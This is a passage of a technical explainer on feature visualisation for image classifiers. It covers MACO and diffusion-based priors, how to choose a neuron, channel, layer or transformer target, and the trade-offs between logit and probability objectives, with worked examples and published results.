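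Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), removes the choice altogether. It writes each coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$, sets $r$ to the average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phase:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\bigr]$$

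where $D$ is the set of photographs. The search can move the crests of the waves but can't make a fast wave any stronger. Experiments on human vision motivated this choice, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Unlike a change of basis, the constraint rules out most images and so does change the maxima. It also halves the number of values to optimise and leaves no penalty strength to tune.

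MACO needs only two random transformations. One adds uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the pixels. The other enlarges a crop that covers 25% of the image on average. The optimisation takes 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0.

Fel and colleagues optimised images for 500 ImageNet classes and tested whether six other classifiers recognised the intended class. For images made with ResNetV2, VGG16 recognised 90% of the MACO images and 20% of the Fourier images. For images made with a vision transformer, it recognised 50% and 30%. This is fairly good evidence that MACO images contain less noise specific to one network. A second measure, FID, compares the optimised images with real photographs as a group, and lower values mean a closer match. MACO's advantage on this measure was much smaller for ResNetV2, with a score of 313 against 318 for the Fourier method.

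Removing the crops and the added noise from MACO more than doubled the average logit on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, from 5.05 to 11.7, but worsened the FID from 208 to 325. Protecting the image from noise therefore lowers the activation even when the magnitudes are fixed.

The constraint can also hide some of what a network has learned, including its flaws. Fel and colleagues concede that revealing this may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. For example, a target that responds to a fine grid across the whole image needs a few very strong waves, which MACO doesn't allow. Every MACO image must also contain the full energy of an average photograph, so regions that don't matter to the target get filled in too. To mark these regions, Fel and colleagues average the pixel gradients over the whole run and make the areas with small gradients transparent.

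### Searching the output of a generator

Hand-written penalties mostly control local properties such as smoothness and colour, so an image optimised for "bell pepper" may still show scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The optimiser can easily raise the activation by adding another shiny green patch, but arranging thousands of pixels into a single object is hard when each pixel changes separately.

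In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and others addressed this problem with a learned prior, which the survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes. They trained a generator network $G$ to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The codes were the activations of a fully connected layer in CaffeNet, and the generator learned to reconstruct the image behind each one. It also had to fool a second network trained to tell its images from real ones. The search then adjusts the code $h$ instead of the pixels:

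$$h^* = \arg\max_h \bigl(a(G(h)) - R(h)\bigr)$$

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator. A small change to the code can alter a whole object, and the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. Nguyen and colleagues found the results far more realistic than those of earlier methods, with whole candles and more natural colours. However, the images for a unit varied little and resembled the nine photographs that activated it most.

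A follow-up method added random noise at every step and a learned model of which codes are realistic. Nguyen and colleagues explain the idea with this update, written here for pixels:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y_c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The first gradient raises the probability of the chosen class $y_c$, the second makes the image more realistic, and the last term is random noise. The noise makes the procedure sample various likely images instead of converging on a single maximum.

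### Diffusion models and EnergyDPS

Recent methods use diffusion models as the prior. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, so that the generated image activates chosen neurons. DiffExplainer is similar but optimises "soft" words, which are lists of numbers that need not match any real word.

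In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that a prompt can express only some images. An internal feature may respond to a curve or texture that words can't describe well. In their test on one such feature, DEXTER reached an activation of at most 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This illustrates the objection, but it comes from a single feature and a rival's test.

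They also have a more general objection to regularised ascent, including MACO and VITAL, a method from 2025. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the target's activation, finds the highest point of the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\bigl(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr)$$

In high dimensions, the point of highest probability density can be very unlike a typical sample. An example is a vector of $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where every number is zero, yet almost all samples have a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. The probability that a sample is less than half that length is at most $\exp(-9d/64)$, which is below one in a million for $d = 100$. If the numbers were pixels, the most probable image would be uniform grey, but almost every sampled image would be full of speckle.

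The example shows that optimised images can differ from typical ones, but not how much they differ for a given network. The difference matters only if the researcher wants a typical image. Someone who wants to know what maximises a target has good reason to look for the peak.

Zhou and colleagues want typical images, so they aim to draw samples from

$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\exp(\beta s(x))$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta \geq 0$ sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions that reach a given average activation, this one departs least from $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

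Suppose there are only three images, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations 0, 1 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. With $\beta = 2$, they become about 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72. The third image becomes more likely, but the other two keep some probability, whereas maximisation would return only the third.

Their sampler, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to stand in for $p$. At each denoising step, the program:

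1. estimates the finished image from the current noisy one;
2. runs this estimate through the network and computes the target's activation;
3. takes the ordinary denoising step;
4. adds a small multiple of the activation's gradient with respect to the noisy image.

EnergyDPS draws from $q_\beta$ only approximately, because the exact correction at each step depends on a distribution that nobody can compute. The gradient in the last step is a substitute for that correction.

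Zhou and colleagues tested it on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, with features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder as targets. They compared three methods on 100 randomly chosen features, adjusting each to reach a similar activation. Raters saw four images per feature without the method's name, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. There were four human raters and two AI models:

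| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Zhou and colleagues report average human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These figures match the averages for only the first three of the four raters. With all four included, the averages are about 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79.

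Every rater gave EnergyDPS the highest score, but its lead over MACO falls from 0.86 to about 0.30 without the third rater. Zhou and colleagues also may not have tested the phase-only version of MACO. They cite Fel and colleagues for MACO, but they expand the name differently and describe a method that optimises pixels directly.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for their version of MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

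*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies a diffusion model itself, optimising images for features inside it. The search adjusts the compressed representation in which the model works, and needs regularisers designed for that representation. It starts from an image that the model generated with the feature amplified, so some of the content is present before optimisation begins.

### What the prior adds to the image

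A stronger prior makes it harder to tell what the network contributed, which is why Fel and colleagues avoided learned priors. The scattered pieces in the bell pepper image may be a failure of the search, or they may accurately reflect what the classifier learned, because it can recognise peppers from shiny green skin without having learned their overall shape. A generator trained on photographs will tend to draw a whole pepper in either case, so its image can't show which explanation is right.

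Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They held one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 and added a second objective that rewarded similarity to a text prompt about a great white shark. As they increased the prompt's weight, the images' content changed greatly, although the feature stayed about equally active. A high activation therefore leaves much of the image undetermined, and whatever else guides the search can fill in the rest.

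The choice of diffusion model matters too. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on 70,000 face images, one automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed. They acknowledge that even a broad prior favours natural-looking images and may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

Running the same target under several regularisers can help separate what the network responds to from what the regulariser adds. If an object appears with one generator but not with MACO or the Distill settings, the generator may well have added it. If the object appears under all of them, that is stronger evidence that the network responds to it, although priors trained on the same photographs can share a bias.

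## Choosing a target inside the network: neuron, channel or layer

The regulariser limits which images the search can produce, but the objective $a(x)$ determines what those images show. A researcher who wants to study the inside of a convolutional network usually chooses one of three targets. Olah and colleagues write them like array indices, with the horizontal position, the vertical position and the channel in that order, and a colon for "all values":

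| Target | Notation | Objective | Typical image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x,y,z] | The activation at one position in one channel | One pattern at one place |
| Channel | layer[:,:,z] | The sum or mean of the activations at all positions in one channel | The same pattern repeated across the image |
| Layer | layer[:,:,:]² | The sum of the squared activations at all positions in all channels | An exaggeration of what the layer already detects in the starting image |

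The neuron objective helps show what activates a unit at a particular position, while the channel objective helps show what a filter responds to anywhere in the image. The layer objective brings out whatever a whole layer detects in a given picture. Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, maximises the mean over a channel by default, according to its *Native Objectives* documentation. If the user chooses a neuron instead, Lucent uses the one at the centre of the map unless the user specifies another position.

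### The three objectives on a 2-by-2 map

Suppose a layer has only one channel, with four positions and this activation map:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives the value of each objective and its derivative with respect to each of the four activations, which are listed row by row from the map.

| Objective | Value | Weights on the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron at the first position | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
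| Channel mean | 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Sum of squares | 10 | (6, 2, 0, 0) |

Each activation has its own gradient, a list of pixel changes that would raise it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective is the sum of these four lists, each multiplied by its weight. The neuron objective uses only the first list, and the channel objective uses all four equally. The derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$, so the sum of squares gives the first list three times as much weight as the second and gives no weight to the other two.

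The difference grows as the search continues. Suppose the four activations could change independently, and each step raised them by 0.1 times their weights. After ten steps, the neuron objective would give (4, 1, 0, 0) and the channel mean (3.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0.25). Under the sum of squares, each activation would grow by 20% per step and reach (18.6, 6.2, 0, 0), widening the gap between strong and weak activations. In a real network the positions share pixels, so they can't change independently, but the sum of squares still gives the largest weights to the strongest activations. The same applies across channels, so if a layer responds strongly to a dog and weakly to a building, maximising its sum of squares will mostly make the image more dog-like.

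Using the sum instead of the mean for a channel changes every weight from 0.25 to 1. The gradient points in the same direction but is four times larger, so the step size and the strength of any penalty may need adjusting.

Libraries also define the layer objective differently. In Xplique, another open-source library, the default is the mean of the absolute activations. In the example, its weights are (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0), so it amplifies both active positions equally. Xplique's other option is the plain mean, which pushes all positions up whether or not they are active, so it no longer selectively amplifies what is already there.

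If the researcher takes activations from before the ReLU, where they can be negative, squaring also makes the search push negative activations further below zero. An activation of −2, for example, contributes 4 to the sum and has a weight of −4. The image then exaggerates the absence of some features as well as the presence of others.

### One pattern or a repeated one

A channel applies the same filter everywhere, so a pattern that activates it at one position will also activate it at another. Lucent's documentation gives this as the reason channel images repeat a pattern, while neuron images should contain it only once. The activations at two positions match exactly only if the pattern shifts by whole strides and stays away from the borders.

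An edge filter that subtracts each pixel in a single row from its right-hand neighbour shows how the repetition arises. For one neuron, the gradient is −1 for the left pixel and 1 for the right, so the search creates one edge and leaves all other pixels unchanged. On the whole-channel objective, a striped row scores higher than a row with a single edge. The stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 give differences of 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, which sum to 3 after a ReLU, while the single edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives a sum of 1.

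Without the ReLU, both rows sum to 1. The differences always add up to the last pixel minus the first, whatever the pixels in between. Taking the target from before the ReLU avoids zero gradients, but it can make the channel mean useless for an edge filter in the first layer. Deeper in the network, the non-linear functions in earlier layers prevent this exact cancellation.

The two objectives can also rank images differently. Suppose one image contains a large object and gives the activation map (4, 0, 0, 0), while another contains a texture and gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The neuron objective at the first position scores the object higher (4 against 1.5), but the channel mean scores the texture higher (1.5 against 1). A channel image covered in small fragments is therefore weak evidence that the filter detects a texture, and a neuron image for the same filter is a useful check.

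### DeepDream and the starting photograph

DeepDream is gradient ascent on the layer objective, usually starting from a photograph. TensorFlow's tutorial implements it by maximising the activations of a chosen layer. With the original code from Mordvintsev and colleagues, the user supplies the image and chooses the layers, the number of iterations and how far to zoom in.

A photograph is a poor starting image for studying one channel, but the layer objective benefits from its content because the gradient mainly strengthens activations that already exist. Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate this feedback with a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. Each step makes the cloud more birdlike, which raises the bird-related activations and gives them more weight in the next step, until a detailed bird appears.

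The photograph influences which objects appear. In the examples, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared on leaves. The training data also matters, and the network that produced animals in clouds had been trained mostly on images of animals.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from noise, using a network trained on photographs of places. They applied the method repeatedly to its own output, zooming in slightly after each round. Without a starting photograph, the result still depends on accidental differences in the noise, which the layer objective magnifies, and on which channels tend to have large activations.

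If DeepDream produces a bird in a photograph of clouds, this suggests that the chosen layer contains features useful for recognising birds. It doesn't show which channels are responsible or what the layer would detect in a different photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues claim only that the method gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are.

### How depth and receptive field change the image

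The layers of GoogLeNet run from conv2d0, which takes the pixels as input, through mixed3a to mixed5b. Each "mixed" layer combines filters of several sizes, from 1 by 1 to 5 by 5, so neurons in the same layer can have receptive fields of different widths. These widths can be calculated from the filter sizes and strides. A neuron in conv2d0 depends on 7 by 7 pixels, and the largest receptive fields are 59 pixels wide in mixed3a, 171 in mixed4a and 587 in mixed5a. The input is 224 pixels wide, so a neuron in mixed5a can depend on the whole image.

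Early layers can detect only simple patterns. When Mordvintsev and colleagues applied the layer objective to lower layers, they got strokes and simple ornaments, which they attribute to those layers' sensitivity to edges and their orientations. In the middle of the network, Olah and colleagues found that unit 97 of mixed4a responds to curves. Unit 143 of the same layer responds mainly to fur, but a photograph of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur also activated it. In a later layer, unit 9 of mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball.

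Depth also affects the choice between a neuron and a channel. Optimising a neuron in conv2d0 can change only 49 of the image's 50,176 pixel positions, about 0.1%, and leaves the rest as noise. Random shifts make the result worse because, in the Distill settings, they can be much larger than the neuron's 7-pixel window. The window therefore covers a different part of the image at most steps, and the pattern spreads over a wider area as many overlapping attempts. For early layers, it is easier to use a channel or, in the first layer, to look at the filter directly.

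In mixed5a, a channel has only 7 by 7 positions, and each neuron's receptive field covers most or all of the image. A neuron image can still concentrate its pattern in one place, because pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have more influence on the neuron. With two layers of 3-by-3 filters, for example, the central pixel reaches the neuron along nine paths and a corner pixel along one. Units in a fully connected layer have no position, so there is no choice to make between neuron and channel.

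Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar progression in MobileNet, a small convolutional classifier. Early channels produced edges and fine textures, middle channels produced honeycombs, grids and spirals, and late channels produced fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. They suggest that the tiling in middle and late layers may help the network recognise objects at different positions and sizes. But maximising a whole channel favours tiling in any convolutional network, so the tiling may reflect the objective more than what MobileNet learned. Images of single neurons from the same channels would help distinguish these explanations.

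Bladon and Bent maximised a different kind of target, the predicted response of whole brain areas. Their images also grew coarser and more complex from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to V4. They used identical settings for every area, which makes it less likely that the settings caused the trend.

Inner neurons are a harder test for a regulariser than classes, because they have no label specifying what the image should contain. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method that aligns the optimised image with the statistics of real images. It reports two user studies, one comparing images for inner neurons with photographs that activate them and one on classes. In both, participants found VITAL's images more understandable than those of earlier methods. Because real images guide the optimisation, a close resemblance to them isn't enough to confirm what the neuron responds to.

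### Negative targets

To find out what suppresses a unit, a researcher can maximise $-a(x)$ instead of $a(x)$. Olah and colleagues mention that optimisation can provide such a "very negative example". In Lucent this takes only a minus sign, because users can combine objectives with ordinary arithmetic. Xplique uses a negative multiplier, and its guide includes an objective that raises one logit and a layer while lowering a channel with a weight of −5.

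The target should be the value before the ReLU. The neuron from the earlier example has weights (3, 4). Among images of length 1, its lowest weighted sum is −5, at (−0.6, −0.8), the exact opposite of the image that activates it most. After the ReLU, every image with a weighted sum of zero or less gives an output of 0. Half of all possible images do, and a search for the lowest output stops at the first one it reaches. Lucid's pre-ReLU layers are therefore useful for negative targets too.

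The ReLU turns both −5 and −0.1 into 0, so a very negative value has the same effect on the rest of the network as a slightly negative one. An image optimised for a very negative value shows which patterns would cancel out evidence for the feature, for example when both occur in the same photograph. For a linear neuron this is the opposite pattern, but deeper in the network it can be quite different.

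The same care applies to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers. Its output falls to about −0.17 when the input is around −0.75, then returns towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A search that minimises the output would settle at this shallow dip and miss the more negative inputs, where suppression is strongest.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used negative targets to study the visual cortex of macaques. They trained deep networks to predict the responses of individual neurons and kept the models that predicted well, which covered 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. Starting from noise, they optimised one image to raise a model neuron's response and another to lower it. They also searched 1.2 million photographs for those with the highest and lowest predicted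 responses.

All these images had the same overall intensity within the neuron's receptive field, so a suppressing image couldn't simply be a fainter one. Karantzas and colleagues concentrated on neurons that respond in a graded way to most images. They found that many neurons fire more than at rest for one feature and less than at rest for another. This requires a resting rate well above zero, since a silent neuron can't fire less, just as a ReLU's output can't fall below zero. They concede that equal intensity doesn't fully equalise contrast for non-linear neurons, so contrast may explain some of the suppression.

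### Targets in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no channels in the convolutional sense. ViT-B/16, a common model, has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Researchers call each patch's list of 768 numbers a token, and the model adds one extra token whose final values it uses for classification. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of methods for comparing networks with brains, matches these parts to those of a convolutional network:

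| Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|
| Spatial position | Token |
| Channel | One of the 768 hidden dimensions, across all tokens |
| Neuron | One hidden dimension of one token |

This gives 197 × 768 = 151,296 candidate neurons at each layer. The match is useful but imperfect. As *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) explains, a transformer adds information about position to each patch, so the same pattern may activate a hidden dimension differently in two places. Self-attention also passes information between tokens from the first layer on, so a token can carry information from patches other than its own.

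Ghiasi and colleagues used the equivalent of a channel objective:

$$a(x) = \sum_p A_{l,p,i}(x)$$

Here $A_{l,p,i}$ is the $i$-th number in the list for patch $p$ at layer $l$. They took these numbers from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The block expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU and compresses the result back to 768. The best targets were the 3,072 values just after GELU. Each image took 400 steps with Adam and at most 90 seconds on one graphics card. At every step, the program averaged over eight copies of the image with random shifts of up to 32 pixels, colour changes and added noise. A small total variation penalty kept the result smooth.

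The exact location of the target matters more in a transformer than in a convolutional network. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of a heat map method, notes that transformers have no single equivalent of a convolutional feature map. Researchers could use tokens, attention maps or any of several points along the main path through the network, so "layer 5" alone does not identify the target.

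Zhu and Cangelosi optimised dimensions of the 768-number vectors between the blocks of ViT-B/16, combined across all tokens, and found the results harder to interpret than those for convolutional networks. They attribute this to self-attention, but the choice of target could explain much of the difference, since Ghiasi and colleagues had already got poor images from a closely related place, the inputs to the attention layers. Zhu and Cangelosi also suggest that larger models tend to produce more abstract images, but the evidence is weak because their largest model was the only transformer among the four.

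Attention can move information anywhere in the image, but Ghiasi and colleagues found that activations mostly stay near the part of the image that causes them. In every layer except the last, maps of a unit's activation across the patches roughly outlined the relevant part of a photograph. Maximising a unit at a single token should therefore often produce a local pattern, as maximising a single convolutional neuron does. This isn't guaranteed, as the mismatch for the feature labelled "Despair" showed.

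In the last layer, the position of the target hardly matters. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classifier to individual patches, it classified 75.75% of ImageNet images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% when applied to the classification token as usual. Each patch in that layer must therefore contain much of the information about the whole image, so targeting one token there is unlikely to isolate one part of the image.

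The usual progression with depth appears in transformers too. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* applies the method of Ghiasi and colleagues to five models with the same architecture but different training. Early neurons mostly responded to similar low-level patterns. Later neurons responded to textures in three of the models, including SAM, which outlines objects. In CLIP they responded to recognisable things, and in DINOv2 to complex abstract shapes. The neurons were sampled at random, which guards against selecting the most striking ones, but the descriptions come from looking at a small number of images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used dataset examples instead of optimisation, and its human raters also found mostly local patterns, such as edges and curves, in the early layers.

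In a network that reuses its layers, the researcher has to specify the pass as well as the neuron to maximise. The neurons in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* had identical weights at every pass, so their images changed from pass to pass only because the block's input did.

Even a well-chosen unit may respond to something broader than its optimised image shows. For one unit in layer 10 of a CLIP model, Ghiasi and colleagues generated an image resembling skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated the unit most also included zombies and bloody weapons, which suggests a general theme of death. Another unit's image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated it most suggested that it responds to many copies of any object.

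### Matching the question to a target

The table covers single units and whole layers. Class outputs and weighted combinations of neurons can also be targets, but they raise problems of their own.

| Question | Target | Objective and starting image |
|---|---|---|
| What does this filter respond to anywhere in the image? | Channel | Mean over all positions, from noise |
| What does one copy of the pattern look like, and how large is it? | Neuron, away from the border | Activation before the ReLU, from noise |
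| What does this layer detect in my photograph? | Layer | Sum of squares, from that photograph |
| How do features change with depth? | Several channels in each layer | Channel mean with the same settings throughout, from noise |
| What suppresses this unit? | Neuron or channel | Negative of the value before the ReLU or GELU, from noise |
| What does a vision transformer's hidden unit respond to? | Feed-forward unit | Sum over all patches of the value after GELU, from noise |
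| What does that unit respond to at one place? | Feed-forward unit at one token, before the last layer | Its value at that token, from noise |

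## Choosing a class target: logit or probability

For each class $k$ of a classifier, the optimiser can maximise either the logit $z_k$ or the probability $p_k = \exp(z_k) / \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, which the softmax computes from all the logits. The two targets can lead to different images. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, the first class has a probability of 0.665. Raising its logit to 3 gives 0.844. Leaving it at 2 and lowering the other two to 0 and −1 also gives 0.844, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probability of "dumbbell" can therefore rise when the image shows no more of a dumbbell but less of everything else.

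### The class images of Simonyan and colleagues

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit for this reason in 2013. They wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question, so they maximised

$$z_k(x) - \lambda \|x\|^2$$

The second term is an L2 penalty, which keeps pixel values close to zero. The network was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. Optimisation started from a blank image, which represented the average training image. That average was then added to the result.

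The images were recognisable, though a single image often combined several aspects of a class. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability. They described the results as "not visually prominent" and took this as support for their reasoning, but gave no measurements.

### The gradients of the three objectives

A third objective is the logarithm of the probability:

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

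The last term is known as the LogSumExp of the logits. Its gradient is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, so

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the original function divided by its value. Multiplying by $p_k$ therefore gives the gradient of the probability itself:

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \Bigl(\nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Bigr)$$

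For any given image, $p_k$ and $\log p_k$ have gradients that point in the same direction and differ only in length.

With logits 2, 1 and 0, the slope of $\log p_1$ is 0.335 with respect to the first logit, −0.245 with respect to the second and −0.090 with respect to the third. The positive slope always equals the negative slopes combined in size, because the probabilities add up to 1.

The next table shows how fast each objective rises with the target's own logit:

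| Current $p_k$ | Logit $z_k$ | Log probability $\log p_k$ | Probability $p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

A search that starts with 1,000 equal logits is in the first row. With a fixed step size, ascent on $p_k$ moves a thousand times more slowly than ascent on $\log p_k$. Adam largely removes this difference because its scaling of the steps cancels a constant factor of 0.001. The cancellation isn't exact because $p_k$ changes during the run and Adam's running averages lag behind those changes.

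Near a probability of 1, both $p_k$ and $\log p_k$ level off, while the logit can keep rising. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) points out that, at limited numerical precision, the softmax stops responding to increases in the largest logit. In single precision, $p_k$ rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds a single competing logit by about 17. The computed gradient with respect to the target logit is then zero, and the gradient with respect to the competing logit is negative and tiny.

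### Why logit images might look better

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues write that they have found that maximising logits produces better-looking images than maximising probabilities. The standard explanation, from Simonyan and colleagues, is that the search can raise a probability by pushing down the evidence for other classes. Olah and colleagues add that the softmax may also be hard to optimise through.

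Researchers working on adversarial examples had met this second problem and used the LogSumExp form, which amounts to maximising $\log p_k$. This form is also numerically safer. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) explains that taking the logarithm of a computed probability can lead to a division by zero, whereas the gradient of the log-softmax involves no such division. But Olah and colleagues found that the LogSumExp form seemed no better than the raw probabilities.

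The derivation helps explain this. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the gradient's direction, so maximising the log probability still pushes rival classes down just as much. It removes the factor $p_k$, but Adam, which Olah and colleagues used, had already compensated for most of that factor's effect. Both explanations therefore predict little improvement, so the result isn't evidence for one over the other.

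The standard explanation, that the optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the other logits, is weak for the start of a run. Suppose 1,000 classes have equal logits, whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other. The gradient of $\log p_k$ is then the gradient of $z_k$ minus the average of all 1,000 gradients. That average is only about 3% as long as each gradient, so the gradients of $\log p_k$ and $z_k$ are almost the same, and maximising either one starts by adding features of class $k$ to the image.

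Suppressing rivals matters more when a few of them dominate. With logits 2, 1 and 0, and gradients again at right angles, the part of the gradient that lowers the rivals is 78% as long as the part that raises the target. Real classes share features, so their figures will differ.

The penalty may also have caused trouble for Simonyan and colleagues. Suppose all 1,000 logits start at 0, the target's logit is a linear function of the pixels, and raising it leaves the other logits unchanged. If the L2 penalty is just strong enough to stop the logit run at $z_k = 20$, the same penalty stops the other two much earlier:

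| Objective | Final logit | Contrast relative to the logit image |
|---|---|---|
| $z_k$ | 20 | 100% |
| $\log p_k$ | 7.4 | 37% |
| $p_k$ | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The probability image is practically blank, even though the evidence for rival classes hasn't fallen. A probability can rise by less than 1, and the L2 penalty on a visible pattern would be larger than that. Using Adam doesn't change the result, because the nearly blank image is the true maximum. Simonyan and colleagues don't report whether they weakened the penalty when they tried probabilities, so their disappointing images don't show that suppressing rival classes was the cause. The Distill recipe has no L2 penalty, so the penalty can't explain the poorer images that Olah and colleagues saw.

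### The image prior inside a logit

Rearranging the formula for $\log p_k$ gives

$$z_k = \log p_k + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

Maximising a logit is therefore the same as maximising the log probability plus a bonus for evidence of any class at all.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, treat $\exp(z_k)$ as proportional to the joint probability density of image $x$ and class $k$. Summing over the classes gives the density of images regardless of class, so this bonus, the LogSumExp term, acts as a prior built into the network. If this prior resembles the distribution of real photographs, it could make logit images look more natural, which would be a further reason to prefer them when there is no other strong prior.

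Srinivas and Fleuret tested part of this idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an 18-layer ResNet with an extra term that brought the implicit density closer to the real data. The network's logit gradients became more structured and better at marking relevant pixels. Pushing the density away from the data had the opposite effect. The extra term also reduced accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. The experiment concerned heat maps, so it supports the explanation for class images only indirectly.

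However, the implicit prior has no effect on how the network classifies an image. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged but changes every logit gradient by $\nabla g(x)$. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, a convolutional classifier. The altered network gave the same final outputs as the original, but its logit heat maps highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class. Further training wouldn't correct this, because the training error depends only on the probabilities.

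A class image made from that network's logits would probably show something irrelevant in the corner too. A feature in a logit image may therefore have no influence on the classification, if it raises all the logits equally. The example doesn't show that ordinary logit images are misleading, because nobody tampers with a typical network in this way.

### A measured comparison on 3D shapes

Most evidence on the choice of target consists of researchers' impressions of images. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, measured the difference for PointNet, a classifier of 3D point clouds trained to recognise 40 classes, such as airplane and chair. A diffusion model that was given the intended class turned noise into shapes, and the gradient of the chosen target steered it at every step.

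| Target | Classified as intended | Distance from real shapes in PointNet's features (FID) | Point-by-point distance from real shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| Log probability | 61.5% | 0.009 | 0.045 |

The shapes made with the log probability were closest to real ones on both distance measures, and Tan recommends this target. In the examples for "airplane", the logit shapes had more stray points and the probability shapes were malformed. But the classifier did not assign almost 4 in 10 of the log-probability shapes to the target class, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to find out what the classifier responds to.

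The probability succeeded much more often than its logarithm, which is surprising because the two gradients point in the same direction. However, the log probability steers most strongly while $p_k$ is small, which is often when the shape is still mostly noise and the classifier's gradient is least reliable, whereas the probability has little effect until the class is already likely. The results may therefore reflect the strength and timing of the steering as much as the target, and they come from a single classifier of point clouds. They are a reason to try the log probability with a diffusion model, but not to expect the same ranking for images optimised from noise without one.

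### The Bayesian case for probabilities

Olah and colleagues accept that a strong generative model fixes the problem with probabilities, and that the probability can then be a principled target. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, set out the argument. A researcher who wants typical images of class $c$ should draw them from $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of images within that class. By Bayes' rule,

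$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x)\, p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

The denominator doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(c \mid x)$$

A learned prior, such as a generator combined with a model of realistic codes, supplies the first term, and the classifier supplies the second, the gradient of $\log p_k$. Using the logit instead would add the network's implicit prior on top of the learned one.

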